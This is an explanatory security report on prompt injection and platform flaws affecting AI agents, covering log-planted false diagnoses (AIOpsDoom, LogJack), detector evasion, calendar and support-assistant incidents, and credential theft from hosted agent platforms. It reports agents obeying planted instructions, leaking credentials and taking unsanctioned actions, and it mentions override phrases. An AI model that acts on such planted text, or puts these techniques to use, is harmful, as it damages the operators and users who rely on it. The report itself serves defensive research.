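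In at least three of the list's ten entries, an attacker can use text to exploit an agent's privileges. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, gives an example of each. Under "Agent Goal Hijack", a hidden instruction in an email leads an assistant to send out a conversation it was supposed to summarise. Under "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", an attacker tricks an agent into treating valid records as old, so it deletes them and emails the data to an outsider. Under "Identity and Privilege Abuse", a powerful access token leaks from one agent to a less privileged one, and an attacker then gets the second agent to make a private code repository public.

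The false payment address fits Tool Misuse best. The agent is still trying to fix payments, so its goal has not changed, but the attacker has supplied a value in its tool call. A team that assesses the listed threats one at a time could miss that a single log entry can trigger more than one of them.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the official announcement of the list (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), names a real incident or exploit for six of the ten entries, but not for Identity and Privilege Abuse. It gives no figures on how often any of the problems occurs, so the list is better evidence of what experts worry about than of which problems are most common.

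MITRE's ATLAS is more useful for recording an attack as a sequence, because it catalogues individual attack techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists new techniques for agents, including poisoning an agent's context, changing its configuration and using its tools to extract data. Zenity, a security company, counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques from its collaboration with MITRE on the additions. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The new name suits the shop's case better, since the attacker uses a configuration tool that is working properly. The shop could record the attack as a prompt injection followed by a tool invocation.

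MITRE's ATLAS catalogue also covers attacks that start with the tool. Its *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* entry describes adversaries who alter a tool that an agent already uses, for instance by changing its description, to gain lasting influence over the agent. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) applies ATLAS to incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can act without continuous human oversight. Sundar writes that the incidents show how systems built around AI introduce "new exploit execution paths", so MITRE regards some of the risk as new. ATLAS describes what adversaries do, so a team needs another way to record mistakes that an agent makes without an attacker.

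ACSC's guidance covers both attacks and mistakes. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published it jointly, and CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The agencies recommend managing AI security within existing cyber security frameworks instead of treating it as a separate discipline. This is close to the view that agents inherit old risks, but the agencies also warn about the confused deputy and say that agents can amplify conventional risks. For threat modelling, they refer organisations to OWASP's work and ATLAS.

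Their advice on using agents is stricter than current commercial practice. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. AWS and Microsoft sell agents that can change production systems, and a checkout service that handles customers' payments is hard to describe as low-risk.

The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, published further advice on 20 August after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the centre recommends isolating agents from other systems, maintaining human oversight and tightly controlling access. The centre calls this advice interim and is still developing formal guidance.

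## Attacks through logs, tickets and support requests

Like the shop's log, cloud providers' logs contain text from outsiders. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) point out in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* that providers record file names exactly as users chose them, along with the "user agent" string that a program sends to identify itself. Investigators need these records to be accurate, but an attacker who expects an AI agent to read them can choose a file name that works as an instruction. Tickets, invitations and support chats give an attacker more room for instructions because they consist mostly of text that somebody typed.

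### How AIOpsDoom gets text into telemetry

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, describes AIOpsDoom, a program that automates attacks on operational agents. The paper assumes an attacker who has no special access and doesn't know which model the agent uses, which inputs reach the logs, or whether an engineer has to approve the agent's actions. The target must run an operational agent and have a public interface, such as a website, that passes some user input into telemetry. The paper also assumes that the defender has not prepared for this kind of attack.

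The attacker first scans the target's public services, for example to learn which web server it runs. AIOpsDoom's crawler then lists the requests the site accepts, such as logging in or adding an item to a basket. Its fuzzer, a program that sends deliberately malformed input, repeats those requests with the attacker's text in the form fields, cookies and headers. The fuzzer also requests pages that do not exist.

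The attacker wants these requests to fail, because well-designed software logs errors in detail. In the study's social network application, a request to follow a nonexistent user produced a log entry containing the username, which was actually the attacker's message. One run of 120 requests against that application produced 29 telemetry entries containing the message.

The errors can also start the agent, because many operational agents begin work when an alert goes off. In the main experiments, the alert went off after more than 100 errors within a minute. An attacker can therefore use one burst of requests to plant the text and get the agent to read it.

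### Why a false diagnosis works better than a command

The planted message gives a plausible cause for the errors, followed by a fix. In one example, it attributes the errors to a web server's outdated encryption support and recommends adding a new software source, which the attacker controls, and upgrading from it. Pasquini and colleagues call the technique "adversarial reward-hacking". The agent's task is already to find a cause and a remedy, and the message lets it do so with almost no effort, so the attacker doesn't have to change the agent's goal.

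For comparison, AIOpsDoom was also used to plant ten standard injection phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, each followed by the same malicious fix. Each phrase was run three times on the configuration that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs, ignored it in 42.9%, and ran out of steps in the rest.

Outside IT operations, OpenAI said in March 2026 that prompt injection had similarly begun to include elements of social engineering, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw AI Agent Flaws Could Enable Prompt Injection and Data Exfiltration* (2026).

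A false diagnosis might also get past a human reviewer. In the social network example, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to its report. An engineer would see a correct internal detail supporting a false explanation. The experiments did not include human reviewers, so it is unknown how often engineers would approve such a report.

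### Success rates

Pasquini and colleagues attacked three applications from the AIOpsLab benchmark: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system. They used two agent designs, ReAct and the more elaborate Flash, each with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to make the agent add a malicious software source, downgrade a service to a version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations of application, agent design, model and attack goal five times.

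A trial counted as a success if the agent settled on the attacker's remedy, whether or not anyone carried it out. Another language model judged each trial, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand.

The attack succeeded in about 90% of the 180 trials (the paper also reports 20 failed runs, which implies 89%). The rate was 97% for the social network, 92% for the shop and 82% for the hotel system. The hotel system recorded outside text only in the URLs of requests, where the required encoding garbled the message. GPT-4o chose the attacker's remedy in 96% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 84%. Flash with GPT-4.1 was the hardest combination of agent and model to attack, but the attack still succeeded in 82% of its trials. When the researchers started this agent without an alert and asked it to look for problems, it chose the attacker's remedy in 11 of 15 runs.

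The online shop in the study closely resembles the one in the running example. However, the two models are old, and the newer one resisted more often.

### Tests on newer models

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026. It planted 32 attack messages in realistic cloud logs, error reports and build output, and ran each one five times per model. The agent had tools to fetch these records and to issue cloud or shell commands, which the test intercepted. In the main condition, the agent's instructions allowed it to fix problems as well as investigate them.

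The table gives the share of trials in which a model's first dangerous command was exactly the planted one, then the share with any dangerous command. The last column gives the rate of dangerous commands on ten harmless records Shah included as a control.

| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
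| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The choice of model matters a great deal. Sonnet never copied the planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in about a fifth of the attack trials and in none of the harmless ones, so the planted text apparently still influenced it. Opus issued dangerous commands about as often in the harmless trials as in the attack trials, so some of its commands were probably ordinary attempts at repair that Shah's pattern-matching rules classed as dangerous.

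Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from acting on it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a planted command as suspicious and removed the attacker's web address, but issued the rest of the command, which was meant to change a production setting.

Shah's results also support the finding about false diagnoses. GPT-4o resisted a message marked as a system override in all five trials, but in all five it obeyed one that cited an invented operating procedure. Telling the agent to report its findings without making repairs helped most models, but Llama still issued the planted command in 30% of those trials. No other model did so in more than 2%.

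An agent with no write tools can still mislead the people who read its reports. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tests models that summarise security logs, using GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model. In one example, an attacker's web request contained a database attack followed by a false end-of-log marker and a verdict that the traffic was harmless. The model described the request as routine.

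### What commercial detectors caught

An owner might use a detector to check logs for injections before the model reads them. Pasquini and colleagues tested three detectors on the agent's input, line by line. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every AIOpsDoom message, while DataSentinel, a research system trained against simulated attackers who adapt, caught 15% of them. None raised a false alarm on clean text.

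Shah obtained similar results with different messages. Microsoft's detector caught one of 32 and Google's Model Armor caught none, though both detected the same messages once Shah removed the surrounding log format. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail does not inspect tool results, so it never examined the logs. When Shah reported the Model Armor result, Google replied that its reward programme did not cover bypasses of its safety guardrails.

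Shah's explanation is that detectors learn from blunt injections, such as orders to ignore instructions, and that timestamps and service names make planted text look like normal operations. A more basic difficulty is that "Downgrade the database to fix this error" is good advice during some incidents, and a detector given only that sentence cannot determine whether the current incident is one of them.

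### Removing outside text with AIOpsShield

Before text reaches the agent, Pasquini and colleagues' own defence, AIOpsShield, replaces everything an outsider could have written, without trying to judge whether it is malicious.

Before deploying the agent, the owner runs AIOpsDoom's crawler and fuzzer against the application with a unique, harmless marker as the message. AIOpsShield searches the telemetry for the marker to find the fields that outsiders can fill. For loosely structured logs, a language model writes a pattern that separates those fields from the rest of the entry, and the tool tests the pattern. For structured data such as JSON, AIOpsShield derives the template directly. The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates.

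During operation, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of each such field with a label. A failed login under a false username becomes a failed login by "User#12". The same input always gets the same label, so the agent can still link fifty errors to one user. Engineers keep access to the original log.

None of the attacks succeeded with AIOpsShield running. The test favoured the defence, which had mapped the application with the same fuzzer that the attack used. A real attacker might find a field that the fuzzer missed or write something that the patterns don't match. The application's owner has an advantage over the attacker, because they can read the source code and add missing entry points by hand. Pasquini and colleagues also recommend checking the patterns manually.

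They tested whether AIOpsShield makes the agent less effective on 12 AIOpsLab tasks, running each task three times with Flash and GPT-4.1. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the agent never solved five of the tasks, with or without AIOpsShield, and the tasks covered only two kinds of fault, a misconfigured port and a missing database user. Neither fault depends on what a customer typed, but others could. For example, if the shop's search crashed only on terms containing a certain character, AIOpsShield would hide that character from the agent.

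Manivannan and Alharthi propose a less drastic separation. They would keep text supplied by clients, but limit its length, mark it clearly as data and never use it to decide which events belong together. The model would still read the attacker's words. Their prototype does not yet include most of these measures, and they say it should not go into production without them.

AIOpsShield cannot protect an agent whose useful input is free text. Replacing the username in a login error loses little information, but replacing the description in a support ticket removes the customer's explanation of the problem. AIOpsShield also does not stop attacks that arrive by routes other than telemetry, such as a malicious tool that an attacker has installed.

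### Tickets and incident reports

Some operational agents start work when someone files a ticket. Pasquini and colleagues consider this ideal for an attacker who is allowed to file tickets, because the attacker then controls both the timing and the content of the agent's task. They did not run a separate experiment with tickets.

In Shah's simulated test, some messages took the form of incident reports, each with a severity rating, a supposed root cause and a repair procedure. One described a crashed payment process and gave instructions to download and install a replacement library from an outside address. In Shah's scenario, such text could come from anyone whose input could cause an error, or who could contribute to the software or its build process. The agent could run arbitrary shell commands, which is more power than many real agents have. Shah recommends human approval for changes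 and a rule that blocks shell commands and changes to permissions outright.

Old tickets can cause trouble without an attacker. Shah's harmless records included resolved incident reports listing repairs engineers had already made, to test whether a model would repeat them. Llama and Opus issued dangerous commands on harmless records, which suggests that some models treat a description of a past repair as an instruction.

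*NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on network operations agents, proposes checking each major change against trusted change records, maintenance windows and a list of approved patches. If a record is missing or doesn't match, the agent should fetch more logs or open a ticket instead of making the change. In the shop, this would stop a false ticket from changing the payment address, as long as people who can file tickets cannot also create change records.

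### A calendar invitation to Gemini

In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed an attack on Google's Gemini assistant through calendar invitations. According to The Hacker News, the attacker sent an invitation with an instruction hidden in the event's description. The instruction had no effect until the recipient asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then read the description along with the rest of the calendar, summarised the recipient's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new event and gave the recipient a harmless answer.

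Anyone who could send the target an invitation could write the text. Gemini had two ordinary permissions, to read the target's calendar and to create events. Together they let private data out, because in many companies the attacker could see the new event. The same happens with the agent that copies customers' details into a contractor's ticket.

Miggo reported the flaw privately, and Google has since fixed it. This was a demonstration by researchers, with no known victims.

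### Instagram's support assistant

Attackers used Meta's AI support system to take over Instagram accounts in 2026. The system, High Touch Support, helped people who had lost access to their accounts, and it could send them password reset links. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) describes videos in which attackers used a VPN to appear near the account's owner, then asked the assistant to link the account to their own email address. Their targets included the Obama White House account and short usernames that sell for high prices.

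Meta says in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that the support tool worked as intended. Separate code failed to check whether the email address in a request matched the one on the account, so the system sent reset links to strangers, who could then log in if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication.

By Meta's account, nobody needed to trick the model with hidden instructions. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* says attackers convinced the chatbot to replace the email address, which suggests the model was easier to manipulate, but it also reports that Meta blames the surrounding verification systems. Either way, the system was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. It had authority to reset passwords, and a stranger supplied a value that made it use that authority on someone else's account.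 Using a model that was better at detecting injections would not have added the missing check.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by the breach, which occurred on 17 April and which Meta discovered on 31 May. Meta told Nebraska that its figure for that state was an upper bound, because some account owners may have reset their own passwords. According to Android Authority, The New York Times put the total affected at about 34,000, with attackers compromising the accounts of roughly 20,000 of them.

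On the day it discovered the problem, Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the reset links the faulty code had produced. It also required a new authentication check for affected accounts and promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool.

### A cloud service's reply to an agent

An agent also has to read the responses from the services it calls. On 1 December 2026, a developer with the username ZengLeiPro reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had returned instructions addressed to an AI agent. He had been using the tool for about an hour to query servers, databases and bills. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), some queries then failed and returned 7,153 bytes of text instead of the usual answer. The text contained requests for the computer's login name and public internet address, the location of the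 project's code, and the agent's own instructions, task and tools.

The developer checked whether someone had tampered with his connection and found that the replies came with a valid certificate for Alibaba's service. According to *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, he got the same text when another program sent the tool's exact identifying string, but a normal response when he changed the version number in it. One other forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

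Alibaba confirmed on 2 December that its systems had sent the text. It said a high rate of calls had triggered this countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. That does not fully explain why the developer also received the text after a single request.

The cloud provider itself wrote this text, and most customers would have no reason to distrust its replies. An agent running the tool on a developer's computer can often read local files and settings and send data elsewhere, and those abilities were enough to do what the text required. The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any other user's agent did. Alibaba has promised to stop returning countermeasures as prompts and to use countermeasures only when it has conclusive evidence of abuse.

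Other tests show that an agent may comply with a request like this. *INFUSE* (2026) is a benchmark that plants injections in several kinds of agent input. In one run, a command's output contained a fake security audit notice, and GPT-4o-mini read the user's cloud credentials, copied them into a project file and then resumed its original task. In another run, the agent was asked to enable remote access, recognised the request as social engineering and refused.

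Providers may find it increasingly easy to write text specifically for agents. Alibaba Cloud's *AI Mode* documentation describes a setting that labels each request from the command-line tool as coming from an agent, for troubleshooting and statistics. A service could also use this label to send agents different text from what it sends people.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests use fixed messages, but a real attacker can change the wording after a failure. Shah cites a 2025 paper by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated all eight defences tested. AIOpsDoom's messages also evaded two detectors completely, even without being adapted to either one.

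Training has made models harder to fool, as the gap between Llama and the Claude models in Shah's table suggests. Yet even a low failure rate may not protect a public system for long. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At the 8.8% rate Shah measured for Claude Opus 4.6, ten attempts would give an attacker about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Shah's data are compatible with a true rate of zero for Sonnet, but also with a rate of 2.3%, at which a hundred attempts would give about a 90% chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not, because a message that fails once may fail every time. However, an attacker who learns from the failures can do better than these figures suggest.

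Attackers can also plant false information that contains no instructions. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) put false entries into a database that describes a large company's code and that AI agents query as a tool. One set of entries described a nonexistent function for cleaning user input. An agent that looked it up concluded that the risk of a database attack "appears to be mitigated". Very crude forgeries failed, but with moderately skilled ones, all nine models accepted the false security claims in all 269 valid trials when the researchers asked about them directly. With open-ended questions, acceptance fell to between 3% and 55%.

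GPT-5.1 rejected the false data when the researchers pasted it into the prompt, but accepted it every time it arrived as a tool result. A warning in the system prompt made no difference. Letting agents compare the database with a second source reduced acceptance to between 0% and 25%, and making the database read-only blocked this route. The attack requires permission to write to the database, so a visitor typing into the shop's search box would need another weakness to carry it out.

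In March 2026, Cloudflare found scripts on its network with comments intended to persuade its automated security checks that the code was safe. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) describes a follow-up test in which seven models reviewed 100 malicious scripts with such comments added, over 18,400 calls. As few as 20 comments cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, while more than a thousand led some models to flag the scripts again. Detection was worst, at 53% across all models, when the comments made up less than 1% of the file. File length may explain part of that drop, because the models caught only 12% to 18% of malicious scripts over three megabytes, regardless of the comments. Attackers can therefore pad a file with harmless code instead of adding persuasive comments.

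## Attacks on the services that host and run agents

An attacker who plants text in a log can't be sure how the model will react to it. Attacking the services around the model can remove that uncertainty. Suppose the shop stops running its agent in its own cluster and rents a hosted agent from a cloud provider. The provider streams the agent's work to the engineers' screens, gives the agent an identity, and runs the code that carries out its tool calls. During 2026, researchers found faults in all three services, across products from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Vercel, which makes tools for web developers.

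### Watching Azure SRE Agent at work

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent sends all its activity through one WebSocket endpoint, an address where a program can open a lasting connection and receive data as it appears, according to longform.social. The service checked that a connecting program had a valid token, but not that the token's holder belonged to the customer whose agent it was, so someone from another company could follow the agent's activity.

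Yanir Tsarimi of the security company Enclave found the flaw, which Enclave described publicly on 20 April 2026. According to PointGuard AI's *A Token Gap Let Outsiders Eavesdrop on Azure’s SRE Agent (CVE-2026-32173)*, he used a free Azure account, about 15 lines of Python and the target agent's web address, which was predictable. He could then watch the agent's operations without its owner knowing, and what he saw included live deployment credentials.

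Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of the flaw, rates its severity at 8.6 out of 10. The record lists a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability, so an intruder could watch the agent but could not command or stop it. The rating covers only the flaw's direct effect. Anyone who copied a deployment credential from the stream could have tried it on the system it belonged to, where the damage would have depended on the credential's permissions.

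The stream would also have helped someone planning a prompt injection. AIOpsDoom assumes an attacker who doesn't know which inputs reach the logs. With access to the shop's stream, an attacker could plant a search term, watch the agent read it, and reword it until the agent did what they wanted.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The product had been generally available since 10 March, about three weeks before Microsoft published the record on 2 April. CISA's assessment, added the next day, lists no known exploitation, though a customer would probably have had little chance of noticing a silent listener.

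Microsoft has since disclosed a more severe flaw in the same product. Callahan reports on forkast.news that CVE-2026-62830, a missing authorisation check, has a severity of 9.9. An attacker could use it to get past the agent's limits and reach other parts of the infrastructure it manages.

### From one AWS agent to its neighbours

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS platform where customers run agents they have built. Each agent runs in its own small virtual machine, isolated from the others. Inside the machine, a metadata service supplies the temporary credentials the agent needs to call other AWS services. These credentials carry the permissions of the agent's execution role, which does the same job as the role the shop's engineers bound to their agent's Kubernetes service account.

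In October 2026, Zenity's research group published an attack on this arrangement, which Zenity Labs' *Security Research* lists as a series called AgentCorruption. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the researchers built a simple agent with Strands, AWS's open-source toolkit, and gave it the toolkit's standard tool for web requests. In the chat, they asked the agent to fetch the contents of the metadata service and send them to the researchers' server, and it did. The attack worked equally well with a tool for running shell commands.

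A more cautious model might have refused, but the researchers blame the platform, because anything in the virtual machine that can send traffic out can reach the metadata service. Other findings support them. BeyondTrust, which sells access-management software, reports that an attacker with one particular AWS permission could read any AgentCore execution role's credentials without involving the model. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* describes the same route in AgentCore's code interpreters, the sandboxes where agents run code. Network restrictions in a sandbox can make a role's permissions unusable there, but an attacker who extracts the credentials can use them elsewhere.

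The AgentCorruption credentials also worked outside AWS's platform, on the researchers' own computer. The execution role determined what the credentials gave access to, and the default role covered all AgentCore resources in the same account and region (a geographic group of AWS data centres). The researchers could list every agent there, download its container image, including the source code, read users' private conversations, and retrieve keys for connected services. They could also call internal agents that their owners had never meant to make public.

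Suppose the shop runs a public chatbot for delivery questions alongside its operational agent, both on AgentCore with the default role. The chatbot has no tool for restarting checkout, but a visitor who prompts it to reveal its credentials can use them to call the operational agent directly and ask for a restart. The visitor no longer has to get text into a log and wait for an engineer to start an investigation.

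The stolen credentials expire after some hours, so the researchers then wrote entries into other agents' long-term memory that would stay in place afterwards. In these entries, they instructed each agent to fetch a web page under the attacker's control before every reply and to follow the directions on it. Users would notice nothing odd about the company agent they were used to.

### How long the repairs took

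According to Zenity's account, as relayed by Cornelißen, Zenity reported the metadata access to AWS on 25 December 2025 and the over-broad default role on 12 January 2026, and AWS moved AgentCore to the second version of the metadata service on 14 February. Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* explains that a program must now send a separate request for a session token before it can read any metadata. According to Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026), this makes exploitation through simple forged requests much harder. The change probably protects less against an agent that can run shell commands, which can send both requests.

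AWS took longer to narrow the default role. It said on 25 February that it was working on the cause, and in April it closed the first report as "informative". When Zenity checked again on 22 June, the role's permissions had not changed. By 29 September, AWS had removed the permissions to call other agents, read private conversations and retrieve stored secrets, and had narrowed several others. Zenity doesn't know exactly when between those two checks AWS made the change, but the role stayed broad for more than five months after the report.

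AWS does not consider any of this a vulnerability. A spokesperson called the behaviour "expected and documented". AWS had given a similar answer in the spring, after Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found that AgentCore's starter toolkit automatically created roles with access across the whole account. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, AWS replied that these roles "should never be used in a production system".

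AWS is right that whoever holds a role's credentials has its permissions, and a customer who had written a narrow role would have limited the damage to one agent. But this is less convincing as a defence of the default, because customers who rely on the default are the least likely to know that they needed to make a choice. AWS later narrowed the role, which suggests that agents could run without the extra permissions.

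Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* reproduces an attack in which one agent reads another's memory, and describes the memory's identifier as the only barrier to access. The attacking agent found the identifier in a file from the other agent's container image, then retrieved the victim's conversation history with one request. Both steps used AWS's ordinary interfaces and looked like legitimate activity, so they would be hard to detect.

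Most of these findings come from companies that sell security products. Zenity (2025) had announced its own protection for AgentCore agents about three weeks before its first report to AWS. But several companies found overlapping problems, and AWS disputes what to call the behaviour rather than whether it occurred. Spcnet.it reports no known attacks using the AgentCorruption chain. Owners of older agents should still check the metadata version and the role, because a new default may not change existing roles and settings.

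In December, AWS announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, according to ITPro. Separate identities would make it easier to tell which agent's credentials an attacker is using, but they limit the damage only if each has narrow permissions.

### A package name that runs commands

A helper function in AWS's Python toolkit for AgentCore offered another way to get a role's credentials. The function installs software packages in a code interpreter by putting the package's name into a shell command. BeyondTrust found that a specially written name could add other commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that the researchers used this to read the temporary credentials of the interpreter's role.

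AWS first relied on an incomplete list of forbidden characters. It replaced the list with a stricter rule, but BeyondTrust bypassed that too, using the syntax for a package's optional extras. Version 1.18.1 of the toolkit fixed the second flaw. Neither bypass broke the virtual machine's isolation.

The attack worked only if a customer used a vulnerable version, had attached a role to the interpreter, and let outside input reach the helper. The last condition is easy to meet by accident. For example, an agent that sets up a project might take package names from a dependency file in a repository that a stranger controls. Passing the name along would be correct behavior for the model, and a detector looking for instructions in English would find none. AWS now advises customers not to pass package names from a model or any other untrusted source to the helper.

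### Google's agents and their managed identities

In January 2026, the security company XM Cyber reported related problems in Google's Vertex AI platform. They affected Agent Engine, which runs customers' agents, and Ray, which spreads computing work across a cluster. Both use what Google calls "service agents", which are not AI agents but service accounts that Google manages on the customer's behalf.

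The Hacker News reports that XM Cyber found someone with minimal permissions could take over one of these powerful identities. The attacker could read all chat sessions, the agents' memories and potentially sensitive files in storage through Agent Engine, and gain full administrative control of the cluster through Ray. Google replied that the services were "working as intended", which leaves customers to check who holds even the harmless-sounding Viewer role.

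A second finding followed in July. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers needed only a single edit permission to create a rogue agent on Google's platform, and that one compromised agent could take over all the others in the same project.

These attacks are harder to begin than AgentCorruption because the attacker must already have an account in the customer's project, whereas AgentCorruption could begin with a member of the public typing into a chat window. Once inside, though, an attacker could reach much the same things on both platforms, namely other agents and other people's conversations. Google and AWS gave similar defenses, saying that the parts behaved as designed. Hardy observed that the compiler at Tymshare also behaved as designed, yet the company lost its billing records.

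### Tool calls that no model made

On 5 August 2026, at the Black Hat USA security conference, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi showed that several products would carry out tool calls that no model had made. They call the pattern CoreBreak. The Hacker News (2026) describes the fault as a failure to verify where a tool call came from. The software treated any data with the right structure as a tool call from the model.

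In several of the attacks, the model never ran, so an injection-resistant model, a system prompt or a content filter would not have helped. Veracode's *Who Authorized That Tool Call?* makes the general point that many defences surround the model, while the application may have other paths to privileged actions.

The attacks had quite different preconditions.

| Product | What the attacker needed | Fix |
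|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore's managed harness | A login that could send requests to the harness | By 31 July, AWS's servers rejected tool calls in a caller's messages |
| Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), forged approval | A way to add or alter events in an agent's session history | Version 2.5.0, 16 July, compares each approval with the recorded call |
| Google's ADK, resumable mode | A way to submit a user message containing a function call, with this optional mode switched on | Version 2.5.0 rejects function calls in user messages |
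| Vercel's harness packages for the coding agents Codex and OpenCode | Malicious code already running in a Linux sandbox, during a session with at least one tool outside it | Versions published on 10 July require a one-time authorisation for each call |

In AWS's case, the attacker put a tool call in the last message of a request. The harness treated it as a call the model had already made and ran the named tool. If the shop's agent worked this way, a contractor with a login for asking it questions could submit a ready-made call to change the payment address, and the harness would make the change without any input from the model. AWS rates the severity of the flaw, CVE-2026-18830, at 8.6.

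Google's approval flaw, CVE-2026-18236, has a higher rating of 9.3 and affected the default configuration. Developers who build agents with Google's ADK library can require a person to confirm each call to a sensitive tool. An attacker with access to the session history could forge that confirmation. ADK did not check that the tool belonged to the agent, that it needed confirmation, or that its name and arguments matched the original request. The flaw matters most for agents on the third rung of the autonomy ladder, which rely on a person's approval.

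Vercel's packages run a coding agent in a sandbox but let it use certain tools outside, for example to look up secrets or deploy software. The relay that passes along these requests accepted them from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script, a condition that malicious code in the sandbox could meet. Vercel rates the two resulting flaws at 6.3, presumably in part because an attacker first had to get code into the sandbox. But a poisoned dependency would be enough to do that, and coding agents often install dependencies.

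An attacker who forges calls for an agent with no sensitive tools gains nothing.

### What stayed open after CoreBreak

AWS fixed its managed service but not Strands, the open-source toolkit that the researchers say the service's harness is built on. If the latest message contains a tool call, Strands skips the model and runs the tool. The Hacker News found this shortcut still in Strands' main code on 5 August. In April, a contributor had proposed removing it and warned of this danger, but the proposal was closed on 19 June without being adopted.

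An application built on Strands is exposed only if outsiders can submit structured messages or alter its stored history. AWS told Ingber and Ivgi that preventing this is the customer's responsibility. In a new page of the Strands documentation, it tells developers to build the message history themselves rather than from input a caller can influence.

The warning is accurate, but it relies on every developer knowing about a hazard that one change to the library could remove. An agent sometimes has to resume a tool call after an interruption, which may be a reason to keep the shortcut, but Strands already has narrower code for this that restores only a call the agent itself stored. Mellafe Zuvic found the same division of labour in LangChain and LlamaIndex.

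In June, Vercel had fixed a different flaw that let a user's program forge approvals for tool calls. Anthropic's model Claude and Anthropic's security team received credit for finding it. Vercel's toolkit can now sign approvals cryptographically, but developers have to turn the feature on.

Ingber and Ivgi gave their demonstration code only to the affected companies. The advisories do not address whether anyone exploited the flaws in a live system before the fixes.

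### Theft from model gateways

Evidence of real attacks is firmer for other software that surrounds models. In November 2026, Amazon reported that attackers had spent about a month stealing API keys from AI applications exposed to the internet. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* lists LiteLLM among the targets. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that holds an organisation's keys for several model providers and forwards requests to them. The attackers used their own AI agents, and used the stolen keys to pay for the model requests those agents needed to steal more keys.

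Amazon learned of the campaign from decoy servers, which received the agents' operating records along with their requests. The records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautions that the attackers did not necessarily break into all of them. Most of the methods were unremarkable. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that the attackers used default administrator passwords, unfinished installations and known software flaws. The agents also tried to reach cloud metadata services, the kind of service that supplied the credentials in AgentCorruption.

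These thieves wanted access to models, not to checkout services. But a gateway also carries the model's replies back to the harness. Someone who took over the shop's gateway could in principle add a tool call to a reply, and the harness would have no obvious way to distinguish it from one the model generated.

### Old cloud errors and new ones

Many of these faults would be familiar to an engineer who had never worked with an agent. Azure SRE Agent's hub accepted a valid token from the wrong customer. AWS's package helper put untrusted text into a shell command, and its default role gave one program access to everyone else's data. Vercel's relay checked a program by a path that the program could supply. The remedies are also familiar, and for all of them an organization could use the threat model it had before it installed an agent, provided it listed the agent's host as an asset.

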